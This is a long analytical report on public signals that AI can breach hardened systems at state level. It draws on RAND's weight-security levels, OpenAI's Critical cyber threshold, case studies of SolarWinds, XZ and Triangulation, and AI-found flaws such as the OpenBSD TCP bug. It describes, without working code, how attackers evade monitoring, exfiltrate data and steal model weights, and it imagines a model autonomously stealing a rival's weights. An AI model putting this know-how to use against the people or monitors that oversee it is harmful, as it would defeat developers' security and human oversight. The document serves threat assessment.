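# Public signs that AI can break into well-defended systems as a state can

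## What is a hardened target, and what would count as AI breaching one as a state can?

Most computer break-ins take little skill, but getting into a well-defended system and staying there unnoticed is much harder. For decades, only a few national intelligence and military services, with large staffs and secret tools, could do it reliably. AI models can now find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that one of its models can do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI has caught up with the best state services, because AI developers and intelligence agencies keep much of the evidence to themselves. The public evidence consists of newly found flaws, test and competition results, and accounts of real attacks.

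### One break-in from start to finish

An imagined engineering firm with a few hundred staff runs a server that lets customers upload files over the internet. The server's program copies each file's name into a fixed stretch of memory without checking that the name fits. That mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is an error in software, or in how it was set up, that lets a person do what they should not be able to do. An attacker with a copy of the program can find the flaw by reading the code. They may also find it by fuzzing, which means running the program automatically on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the program's maker does not know about it.

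To get in, and not just crash the server, the attacker needs an exploit, which is a working program or input that uses the flaw to gain access or control. In this example, the exploit is a file name with exactly the right length and content. The bytes that spill past the end of the space overwrite an address that determines which instructions the processor runs next, so the server starts running the attacker's code. Running code on someone else's machine over a network in this way is called remote code execution.

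The upload program runs under an ordinary account with few rights, so the attacker still cannot read other users' files or switch off the logs. A second flaw, in the operating system, allows privilege escalation, the move from an ordinary account to full control of the machine. Together the two exploits form an exploit chain, in which each one gets past one layer of defence. With full control, the attacker finds a stored administrator password, uses it to log in to the machine that holds the firm's designs, and copies them out a little at a time.

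Some weeks later the maker learns of the upload flaw and issues a fix. The flaw is now an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known but some machines still lack the fix. An N-day is often enough to break into an ordinary company. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND (2024), cites the breach of LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The fix had been out for more than two years. The criminals behind SamSam, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, were using flaws from 2010–2012 as late as 2018. Ready-made toolkits let people with very little expertise probe for such flaws. The telecoms company Verizon (2026) found in its yearly survey of breaches that 31% now start with an exploited flaw, making flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years. These attacks don't require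 an intelligence service, so being able to do all of them would not show that an AI can match one.

### What makes a target hard

Suppose instead that the attacker wants the files of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. The most important files hold its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND interviewed about thirty security and AI experts about what it would take to protect such files, and set out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last.

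A hardened target is a system whose owner has fixed its known flaws, layered its defences, and assigned people to watch for attacks and respond. Fixing flaws promptly comes first because the attacker can then no longer use N-days and must find or buy zero-days. The next step is to reduce the number of ways in. From RAND's third level upwards, staff reach the weights only through a narrow software interface, written with as little code as possible. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that, against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that if enough code is open to attack, someone will find a bug in it.

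At the fourth level RAND adds isolation, including hardware that caps how fast data can leave. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and at one megabyte a second a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy, which gives defenders time to notice. The experts disagreed sharply about the cap, which some called incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and a serious hindrance to legitimate work. They disagreed less about the value of monitoring. RAND recommends automatic alarms, decoys for intruders to stumble into, and hardware that protects the logs so that an intruder who controls the software cannot erase the traces.

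RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at the third level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth, because it assumes that the strongest attackers hold many zero-days at once. If, for illustration, an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, and getting through one didn't help with the next, the attacker would get through four layers one time in 16 and eight layers one time in 256. With a 90% chance per layer, the attacker would get through all eight 43% of the time. Better exploits can therefore undo much of the protection that layering gives, although real layers also include guards and staff vetting, which exploits don't affect.

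Hardening is a matter of degree. In 2024, RAND judged the fifth and highest level of its scale "currently not possible", and did not believe that standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more hopeful about buildings designed only for running models. It argues that developers could build them now from proven technology, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Developers' actual defences probably lie somewhere between ordinary internet-connected systems and these buildings. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced stronger encryption and protection for its weights, isolated testing environments and more monitoring, but outsiders cannot tell from that list which of RAND's levels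 the company has reached.

### What a state can bring to bear

RAND's 2024 report also has a scale for attackers, which sorts operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full and builds on them.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
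|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
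| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Attackers at OC4 and OC5 also have what only a state can give them, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. An OC5 operation can draw on infrastructure and secret access that a service has built up over decades. RAND reserves that level for the handful of operations that the strongest states care about most. OC4 operations are more routine, and the top nations can each run more than 100 of them a year. "State-grade" here means at the level of the most capable national services. It covers both OC4 and OC5, although an OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation.

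The scale measures what goes into an operation, which makes it awkward to apply to AI. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model at once, and these might replace much of the technical labour in an OC4 operation, but they would not provide the access a state gets from a tapped cable or an agent inside a supplier. The scale's budgets can also overstate what a single attack costs. As RAND points out, a state that already owns its exploits and infrastructure pays far less for one more attack than it would to build them.

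The experts agreed fairly well about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5. Some thought third-level defences would keep out everybody, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation. The standard AI would have to meet is therefore least certain for the most capable attackers.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

AI developers have their own yardsticks, which describe the model instead of the attacker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's rulebook for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards before release, or even during development. In cybersecurity it has two thresholds. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking on a large scale, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". For Critical there are two alternative conditions, and either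 is enough:

- With the right tools, the model finds zero-days in many hardened, critical systems in real use and builds working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", without a person stepping in.
- Told only the broad goal, the model works out a "novel" strategy for attacking hardened targets and carries the whole attack through from start to finish.

The first condition is about making exploits. In one of OpenAI's tests, its model Astra built an exploit chain against a hardened browser. When the browser opened a certain file, the chain escaped the sandbox, the closed compartment where a browser runs a page's code, and ran commands on the underlying computer. This is hard to do, but the test didn't include a company to break into, staff watching for an attack, or data to find and steal.

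For the second condition, suppose someone tells a model only to get the weights of a rival's newest system. The model has to choose how. It might take over a maintenance contractor's account, disguise its orders to the machines it controls as ordinary traffic, and change course when a defender locks the account. It would still have to get terabytes past the cap on outgoing data. The attack could use a new strategy without using any new flaw. RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights in 2024, and only four consist of running unauthorised code through software flaws. The others include stolen passwords, bribery and tampering with suppliers.

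A model could therefore meet one condition and fail the other. A model that writes excellent exploits may set off an alarm within an hour of entering a monitored network, and one patient enough to run a long operation on stolen passwords may be unable to find a single zero-day in a modern browser. OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical, and most of the evidence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was about making exploits. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on "fully hardened targets". The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and the threshold gives no number for "many".

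Both conditions also concern an AI that works more or less alone. A model that needed ten criminals to steer it would satisfy neither, even if it let them do the work of OC4's hundred specialists and made them just as dangerous to their victims. That change would show up on RAND's scale but might not on OpenAI's. An AI that stole the weights from a server with four independent layers of defense and a team on watch, without expert help, would pass on almost any reading. Most public evidence is about smaller pieces of such an operation.

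### Signals and their errors

A signal is a public result or event that should change one's estimate of AI's offensive capability. Its lag is the time between a capability existing somewhere and the signal showing it to the public. A false alarm occurs when the signal appears without the capability, and a missed warning occurs when the capability exists but the signal doesn't appear.

Verizon's breach figures show how long the lag can be. They came out in May 2026 and cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so the oldest incidents were about eighteen months old on publication. Verizon noted that the data predate the latest frontier models. Taking the rise in exploited flaws as proof of state-grade AI could also cause a false alarm, because attackers may exploit more flaws for reasons unrelated to AI, and a breach through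 an unpatched server is not evidence about hardened targets.

Some signals can come before any real attack. A developer or an outside researcher can publish a flaw that an AI found in widely used software, a working exploit, a competition result, or a score from a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising or measuring whole attacks. Other signals can only come after an attack, once somebody has noticed it, investigated it and decided to publish. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its rules on AI that improves itself, where it calls a superhuman research agent a "leading indicator" and a sustained fivefold speed-up in model progress a "lagging indicator".

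Early signals are more prone to false alarms, because tests usually lack the defenders and clutter of a real network. With late signals, the greater danger is a missed warning. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state already has such an AI, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard of an attack by now if it did. Hearing of none should lower the first estimate only to about 47%. If the second estimate were 90% instead, hearing of none should lower the first to about 9%.

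## What does a state's intrusion campaign involve, and which parts can public AI results reveal?

The imagined break-in at the engineering firm took two exploits and a stolen password. A state's campaign against a hardened target follows much the same order, but the attackers do far more work before they get in and take more care afterwards. They choose a target and gather intelligence on it, get in, take full control of a machine, move from there to others, stay unnoticed for as long as they need to, copy the data out and cover their tracks.

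Investigators have reconstructed three campaigns in enough detail to show these steps. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, intruders hid malicious code in the updates of a program that companies and government departments use to monitor their networks. In the XZ Utils case of March 2024, a volunteer with a false identity added a backdoor (a hidden way in) to a compression tool that many versions of Linux include. In Operation Triangulation, which the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed in June 2023, attackers used a chain of four zero-days to spy on iPhones.

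Only SolarWinds has a well-supported culprit. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) gave the first detailed account, and FireEye later attributed the campaign to APT29, a group that the US government ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Record reported that Russia blamed the United States for Triangulation, Apple denied the Russian claims, and Kaspersky named nobody. Nobody has publicly shown who was behind XZ. One developer on a security mailing list took odd time-zone stamps on some of the attacker's work as a sign of trips to an intelligence agency. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, joeyh (2024) replied that this was only a theory, since the real maintainer had handled much of that work and it could carry his time zone. XZ still shows what a long campaign takes, even if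 no state ran it.

### Getting in through somebody the target trusts

Attackers first learn who supplies the target, what software it runs and who can approve changes. This research leaves few traces on the victim's machines, so outsiders mostly have to infer it from the route the attackers took. The SolarWinds attackers targeted the maker of Orion, a program that many organisations worth spying on already trusted. Customers' own administrators installed the malicious code as part of ordinary updates. These updates carried SolarWinds' valid digital signature, which computers use to check that an update comes from its maker.

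SolarWinds at first dated the earliest suspicious activity on its systems to September 2019. An Orion release in October 2019 contained changes that seem to have been a test of whether the attackers could insert code. The working version went into releases from 20 February 2020, and in June the attackers, still unnoticed, removed it from SolarWinds' systems. According to TechTarget, the company learned of the attack on 12 December, fifteen months after the first known trace. The fifteen-month figure is uncertain because SolarWinds later revised its starting date.

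The XZ attacker gained access without breaking into anything. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the start to October 2021, when someone called "Jia Tan" sent the XZ Utils project a small, harmless improvement. More followed. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the project, and in spring 2022 several strangers began to complain that he was too slow and should hand it over. He replied that it was a hobby and that his health limited what he could do. Many of the strangers' email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data, so the strangers were probably invented. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023.

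Jia Tan also prepared for scrutiny, arranging to receive the XZ bug reports from Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. In July 2023 Jia Tan had the service switch off a feature that the backdoor later relied on, although that change may have been innocent. Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, inside test files that reviewers would expect to be unreadable. The script that activated it was in the download package but not in the public source code. On several Linux systems, the program that handles logins over SSH, the standard way to administer a server remotely, also loaded part of XZ. The backdoor let the attacker send such a server hidden commands, which it would run without requiring a login. This was equivalent to having a zero-day in the login program, except that the attacker had created the flaw.

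The backdoor lasted about five weeks. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the software developer Andres Freund (2024) described noticing that logins used too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher. When he found the backdoor, 29 months after Jia Tan's first contribution, it had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

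Public tests can measure some of what this took, such as writing useful code and hiding a malicious change in it. They can't easily measure whether an AI could keep up one false identity for more than two years or judge when a tired maintainer is ready to give in.

### Four zero-days in one phone

Operation Triangulation is the clearest of the three on how attackers take control of a hardened device. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), who work at Kaspersky, laid out the steps:

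1. The phone received an iMessage with a malicious attachment and processed it without showing the owner anything. A flaw in an old instruction for drawing fonts, which had been in Apple's code since the early nineties, let the attackers run their own code.
2. A second exploit, about 11,000 lines long, used an arithmetic error in the kernel, the core of the operating system, to read and change the phone's entire memory.
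3. Recent iPhones have hardware that protects the most sensitive memory even from an attacker who has got that far. The exploit went around it by writing to hardware controls that Apple's own software never uses.
4. The attackers now had full control and could have installed their spyware. They chose to clear the traces first and open an invisible browser page that checked whether they had the right victim. Only then did they use a fourth zero-day, in the Safari browser, take control again with a separately written kernel exploit, and load the spyware.

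Larin and colleagues could not explain how the attackers knew about the controls used in the third step. They searched Apple's firmware and published source code and found no reference to them. Apple may once have revealed the feature by mistake in some release. The attackers may also have found it by experimenting on the chip, or obtained internal documents, so part of what looks like brilliant exploit writing may have been espionage. The answer matters for AI because a model could run experiments on a chip but could not recruit an engineer who has the manual.

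Kaspersky (2023) found the campaign through odd traffic on its own Wi-Fi network. Nobody can inspect a modern iPhone from the inside, so its researchers worked from backups. The attackers had deleted the malicious attachments but left altered folders and records of data use. The oldest traces dated from 2019, and the attacks were still going on in June 2023. Kaspersky announced at the time that the targets included the phones of dozens of its own staff.

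### Staying hidden and taking the data

After a customer installed the tampered Orion update, the malicious code did nothing for twelve to fourteen days. It then looked for security tools that might detect it, and disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic. The first messages included the customer's network name in coded form, which let the attackers decide whom to pursue. They seem to have been selective. SolarWinds estimated in May 2021 that they had breached fewer than 100 customers, according to TechTarget's *The SolarWinds attacks*.

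Inside a chosen network, the attackers moved between machines with stolen passwords, never using the one that had got them in from outside. They connected from internet addresses in the victim's own country and gave their servers names copied from the victim's machines. To run a tool, they replaced a legitimate program with it, ran it and then restored the original. Once they had normal remote access, they removed the backdoor that had let them in. They often used separate servers for each victim, so that finding one intrusion would not expose the next. None of these steps depended on a new software flaw. FireEye counted the concealment among the best it had seen in any attack.

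The data they stole included FireEye's own hacking tools, which the company used to test its clients' defences. FireEye announced the theft on 8 December 2020 and found the tampered updates while investigating it. Kaspersky, also a security company, caught intruders in its own network, and Freund found the XZ backdoor while looking into slow logins. If discovery takes an unusually capable victim or that much luck, other campaigns of the same quality have probably gone unnoticed. The three known campaigns may also be less well executed than average, because they were caught.

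### Powers that don't come from hacking

States can also get into systems in ways that need little or no software skill, and RAND collected many examples. A recruiter can hide their ties to a foreign government and persuade an employee who thinks the company is too secretive that helping would serve transparency. An intelligence service can also train people before they apply for a job so that they are strong candidates. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she disagreed with US policy in Central America.

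Tampering with equipment before it reaches the buyer can be just as productive. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the machines' encryption. Dozens of countries used the machines, and the two services read those countries' secret messages for decades. A government can also order a supplier to cooperate, or reach a secret agreement with it. And it can tap phone lines and the main cables of the internet to collect passwords and private conversations without touching the target's computers.

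Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear programme, combined these methods with at least four zero-day exploits, as many as Triangulation used. According to a Yahoo News report that RAND cites, the attackers also set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the enrichment plant at Natanz, where he delivered the code on a USB device. The exploits could not have got into the building without him or someone like him.

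A state can also be patient. US agencies carried out 231 offensive operations in 2011, so one failure mattered little. An expert told RAND that isolated classified networks have about 300 unintended communications with the outside a year. A service that can wait several years needs only one of these to come at a useful moment. If XZ was a state operation, it took up a few people's time over 29 months and achieved nothing, a loss that a large service can easily absorb. A criminal group that has to earn money would probably have given up much earlier.

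### RAND's routes to model weights

RAND sorts its 38 routes into nine groups, and software flaws play a part in several besides the one for running unauthorised code.

| RAND's group | Routes | Role of software exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | All four routes |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Small; mostly deception and guessed or exposed passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Two routes: flaws in its code and in its encryption or login checks |
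| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Little; forgotten copies, wrong settings, weaker logins |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Two routes: flaws in machine-learning software and prompts that make it run code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Helps malware start on isolated machines |
| Physical access | 7 | One route: hacking digital locks, cameras and alarms |
| Supply chain | 3 | Sometimes the way into the supplier |
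| Human intelligence | 5 | None |

On this count, exploiting flaws is the core of nine of the 38 routes, or about a quarter. That share doesn't measure how often attackers use each route, and an attacker needs only one that works. RAND warns that strong protection against one group of routes doesn't make up for a gap in another. An AI that was very good at exploiting flaws but bad at everything else could therefore still steal weights from a developer with weak software defences. As a developer strengthens those defences, an attacker needs the other eight groups more.

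RAND also found eight routes that are probably out of reach for hobbyists, professional hackers and criminal groups but feasible for states. For example, it expects only a few states to be able to break the basic encryption schemes everybody relies on. Planting a hidden weakness in a common standard takes influence over the people who write it.

AI looks able to replace one advantage states have, their large supply of zero-days. RAND lists "direct access to zero-days at scale" as a separate route and describes states getting it by law or by secretly listening in on researchers. A Chinese law, for example, requires researchers to tell the government about the flaws they find. A model that found hundreds of flaws could give a private group the same supply without any legal powers. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible this route was in 2024, and public AI results are directly relevant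 to that question.

### Would strength in exploits carry over to the rest?

A model's skill with exploits may not be a good measure of its ability to run a whole campaign, though there are reasons to treat it as one. Breaking into a modern phone is among the hardest technical tasks in any campaign, and a model that can do it has to understand unfamiliar systems, plan many steps ahead and recover from mistakes. Moving through a network with valid passwords looks easier. In at least one intrusion, the SolarWinds attackers used a modified version of Cobalt Strike, a product that security testers can buy.

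Having many exploits can also make up for weakness elsewhere. Triangulation's spyware did not survive a restart of the phone, but the attackers could infect it again. According to RAND, a large stock of zero-days can defeat monitoring software as well as layers of defense. An attacker who can replace an exploit overnight can worry less about losing it and take risks that Triangulation's attackers avoided.

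This argument seems fairly strong for getting in and taking control, and weaker for staying hidden. Someone writing an exploit can run the target program on their own machine thousands of times and see whether each attempt works, but nobody can practise staying hidden on an exact copy of a victim's network and its staff. An intruder who is still inside after a month also can't tell whether the defenders have missed the intrusion or are quietly watching it. AI tends to improve fastest where it can practise and check the answer, so it could become excellent at exploits well before it is any good at concealment, though skill at one might transfer to the other. Public results are limited evidence on this, because a test that lasts a few days does not show what would happen over fifteen months.

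Another objection is that a shortage of exploits may not be what limits a state, so AI that supplies them could help weaker attackers much more than the strongest ones. For example, an intelligence service with enough exploits for 300 operations a year, but enough experienced staff and trusted access for only 100, can run 100, and doubling its exploits would not change that. A criminal group with enough people for 20 operations but exploits for only one would go from one to 20 if AI supplied the rest.

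The three cases point to different scarce steps. For SolarWinds and XZ it was probably a trusted position at a supplier, which took months to gain for SolarWinds and years for XZ. The people behind Triangulation behaved as if good exploits were hard to replace, since they checked each victim before sending the later stages. The later use of their work fits the example of the criminal group. In March 2026 Google and the security company iVerify described an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna, which a customer of a surveillance vendor had used first. Other attackers then used it against visitors to websites in Ukraine, and later in China to make money. Kaspersky's *Coruna* found that one of the kit's five kernel exploits was an updated version of the kernel exploit used in Triangulation.

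Apple had fixed that flaw long before, so the criminals could use it only on phones without the update. The kit gave them a state-quality tool, but not a spy service's intelligence on its targets or its trusted access. AI-written exploits could spread the same kind of tool without the delay. Public exploit results are therefore better evidence that weaker attackers are catching up in tools than that AI can run a whole campaign as a state does. That would change if experienced operators turned out to be the scarce resource and AI could replace them, which is one reason to watch results from cyber ranges.

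In the table below, "well measured" means outsiders can see AI succeed or fail on real software. "Partly measured" means they can see results only from short or simplified versions of the task, and "invisible" means they have almost no evidence.

| Part of the campaign | Evidence from tests and published flaws | Evidence from real attacks | AI's ability at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, gathering intelligence | Tests usually name the target | Rare glimpses of attackers' preparations | Partly measured |
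| First entry through a flaw | Newly found flaws, working exploits, competitions | Captured exploits, often of unknown authorship | Well measured |
| First entry through deception | Short exchanges and small code changes | Phishing messages | Partly measured |
| Building trust over years | None of that length | Late discoveries such as XZ | Invisible |
| Taking full control of a machine | Exploit chains, competitions | Captured exploit chains | Well measured |
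| Moving between machines | Cyber ranges | Investigators' reports | Partly measured |
| Staying unnoticed for months | Short tests at most | Only the intrusions that somebody noticed | Invisible |
| Taking data out | Cyber ranges, usually with small files | Investigators' reports | Partly measured |
| Covering tracks | Few tests with skilled investigators | Only the traces that attackers missed | Invisible |
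| Insiders, interception, tampered equipment, legal orders | None that test the real powers | Leaks and spy trials, often decades later | Invisible |

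## What does it show when AI finds flaws in software that has been tested for years?

Finding a way in is one of the few parts of a campaign that outsiders can measure well. Developers publish many of the flaws that AI finds, and anyone with a copy of the program can check whether a flaw is real. How much we learn from a find depends on how hard people had already looked. A flaw in a student's weekend project proves very little, but experts and automatic tools have checked some widely used programs for decades. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that almost all the trivial bugs in such programs are gone, so whatever remains is hard to find almost by definition. They wrote for Anthropic, the AI developer that announced the Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026.

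### How fuzzing works and what it misses

A fuzzer for a video player starts with a few ordinary video files. It changes some bytes at random, runs the player on the result and records which parts of the code ran. If a changed file reaches code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. After millions of rounds, the fuzzer can reach code deep in the program, even though it has no built-in rules about video files. Testers usually add a tool called AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't, so that errors that wouldn't otherwise cause a crash are also detected.

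Google's OSS-Fuzz has fuzzed important open-source programs for free since 2016. For each program, developers write harnesses, small pieces of code that feed the fuzzer's inputs into one part of the program. Google's machines run the harnesses around the clock, including on new versions, and report crashes privately to the developers. Jia Tan arranged to receive these reports for XZ.

Fuzzing never tests code that no harness reaches. It also often misses flaws that appear only under rare conditions. If a 32-bit number must have one exact value, for instance, a random guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. Fuzzers also mostly detect crashes, so they can miss a login page that admits the wrong person without causing an error. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview found several ways to bypass logins, as well as mistakes in encryption software that would let an attacker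 forge certificates.

A fuzzer may catch a flaw without showing how serious it is. In November 2024, Syzkaller, a fuzzer for the Linux kernel, reported a mistake that let a program read memory it shouldn't. The mistake also let the program write to that memory, which is much more dangerous, but the checking tool flags only the first bad access.

When a model finds a flaw in well-fuzzed software, it may have reasoned its way to a condition that random changes would almost never produce, or it may just have looked at code that nobody had written a harness for. AI can now fill such gaps. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that engineers at the security company Trail of Bits had used one of its models to build a fuzzing lab, covering dozens of entry points, in less than a day. Flaws found by such a lab are just as useful to an attacker, but they are evidence that AI can do routine testing work quickly,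 more than that it has insight into the code.

When the flaws are new, recall is also a less likely explanation for the model's success. A language model may have read about any flaw that was public before its training, but it can't have memorised a true zero-day, because nobody had published anything about it. It may still have seen a similar flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, searched GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. Fuzzing and reading the code turned up nothing, so the model went through the record of past changes, found a flaw that way and then checked for similar ones elsewhere, as human researchers also do.

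### One search from start to finish

Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code in a closed environment with no internet access. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5. The researchers then start many copies of the model, beginning with the highest-rated files. Each copy gets a different file so that hundreds of them don't report the same bug. The instructions are essentially one paragraph asking the model to find a security flaw.

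Each copy reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that a counter can grow too large for the space meant to hold it. It then runs the program with an input built to test the hypothesis. If the result is unclear, it adds logging or uses a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and looking at its memory, and tries again. At the end, it either reports no bug or writes a report with an input that triggers the flaw.

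For memory errors, AddressSanitizer then confirms the crash. The team had sent the Firefox browser's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found, and all were real. Logic flaws have no such automatic check. The researchers next give each report to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the bug is real and interesting, which filters out bugs that would affect one user in a million. Professional testers check the most serious reports before anyone contacts the program's maintainers.

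### From single flaws to thousands

In autumn 2024 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent built by the company's DeepMind and Project Zero teams, made news by finding a single new memory flaw in the widely used database program SQLite. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

The next year the security researcher Sean Heelan tried OpenAI's model o3 on the part of Linux that shares files over a network. He gave the model only code and instructions, as he describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He first tested it on a flaw he had found by hand. Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and produced 28 false reports. Given about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but another of those runs turned up a flaw Heelan hadn't known about. The new flaw let one connection log a user off and delete the user's record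 from memory while a second connection was still using it. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, so a person still had to do a lot of checking.

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious new flaws in open-source code. According to Axios, the model had debuggers and fuzzers but no special instructions, and Anthropic staff or outside researchers confirmed each flaw. Some flaws could only crash a program.

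Two months later Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Humans had not yet reviewed most of these. Professional testers had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues extended that result to the rest, but the testers see the most serious reports first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

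A comparison on OSS-Fuzz programs, which Google's machines had been testing for years, is easier to interpret than these totals because each model had the same targets and the same number of tries. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from one to five. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at grades one and two, and a single crash at grade three. Mythos Preview caused 595 at grades one and two, and a handful at grades three and four. It also reached grade five, which means complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched programs, or about one in 700 entry points.

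### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security. Mythos Preview found a flaw in how it handles TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. TCP numbers every byte that one machine sends to another. If some data goes missing, the receiver can report which later ranges did arrive, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. When OpenBSD receives such a report, it deletes any gap that has since been filled and adds any newly revealed gap to the end of the list.

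If the list has a single gap and one report triggers both steps, the code deletes the only entry and then tries to attach the new gap to it. This writes to an invalid address and crashes the whole machine. One report should never trigger both steps, because the reported range would have to start both before the gap and after the last byte the receiver had confirmed, which comes after the gap.

But the numbers run in a circle, like the hours on a clock, and start again at zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by taking the shorter way round, which gives the right answer as long as they are less than half a circle apart. It checked that the end of a reported range made sense but never checked the start. Suppose the gap is at 2 o'clock, the last confirmed byte is at 4, and an attacker reports a range that starts at 9. Going forward, 9 is five hours before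 2 and five hours after 4, so OpenBSD counts it as both earlier than 2 and later than 4. Both conditions hold, and the machine crashes.

Anyone able to connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly, but couldn't use the flaw to break in. Carlini and colleagues give another example from FFmpeg, a video program that researchers have fuzzed so heavily that whole papers have been written on how to do it. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mark places that belong to no slice. If a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them is numbered 65,535, so FFmpeg treats empty space as part of that slice and writes outside its memory. Real frames have only a handful of slices, and a fuzzer that alters ordinary videos would almost never build a frame with so many, so the find is fairly good evidence of reasoning. The flaw had been there for 16 years, but Carlini and colleagues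 don't rate it as critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

The age of a flaw can make a find look harder than it was. Nobody reported the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years, but that doesn't mean people spent 27 years searching those lines. The same team found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and considered it relatively simple. The team suggests that people skip some files because they assume someone has already checked them. Part of AI's success probably comes from checking every file.

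### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

Later in 2026, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to search for flaws and tried to exploit every one it confirmed. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that allow privilege escalation. The company announced the model the next day in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, explains how OpenAI divided the work. Scout agents chose code worth auditing, and analyst agents looked for suspicious logic in it. Triage agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). Exploit agents tried to gain full control with modern defences switched on, and the system drafted fixes. People reviewed the findings before OpenAI reported them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways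 to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage and a total cost of $1.21 million. OpenAI tried the exploits on an ordinary desktop version of Linux and in kernelCTF, a competition in which Google pays for exploits against a hardened set-up with less code open to attack. In kernelCTF, 21 of the privilege-escalation exploits worked, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). The last column below divides the total cost by the number in each row.

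| Stage of the Linux run | Number | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of code examined | 5,034 | $240 |
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 | $520 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 | $700 |
| Distinct flaws with a working privilege-escalation exploit | 948 | $1,280 |
| Privilege-escalation exploits that worked in kernelCTF | 21 | $57,600 |

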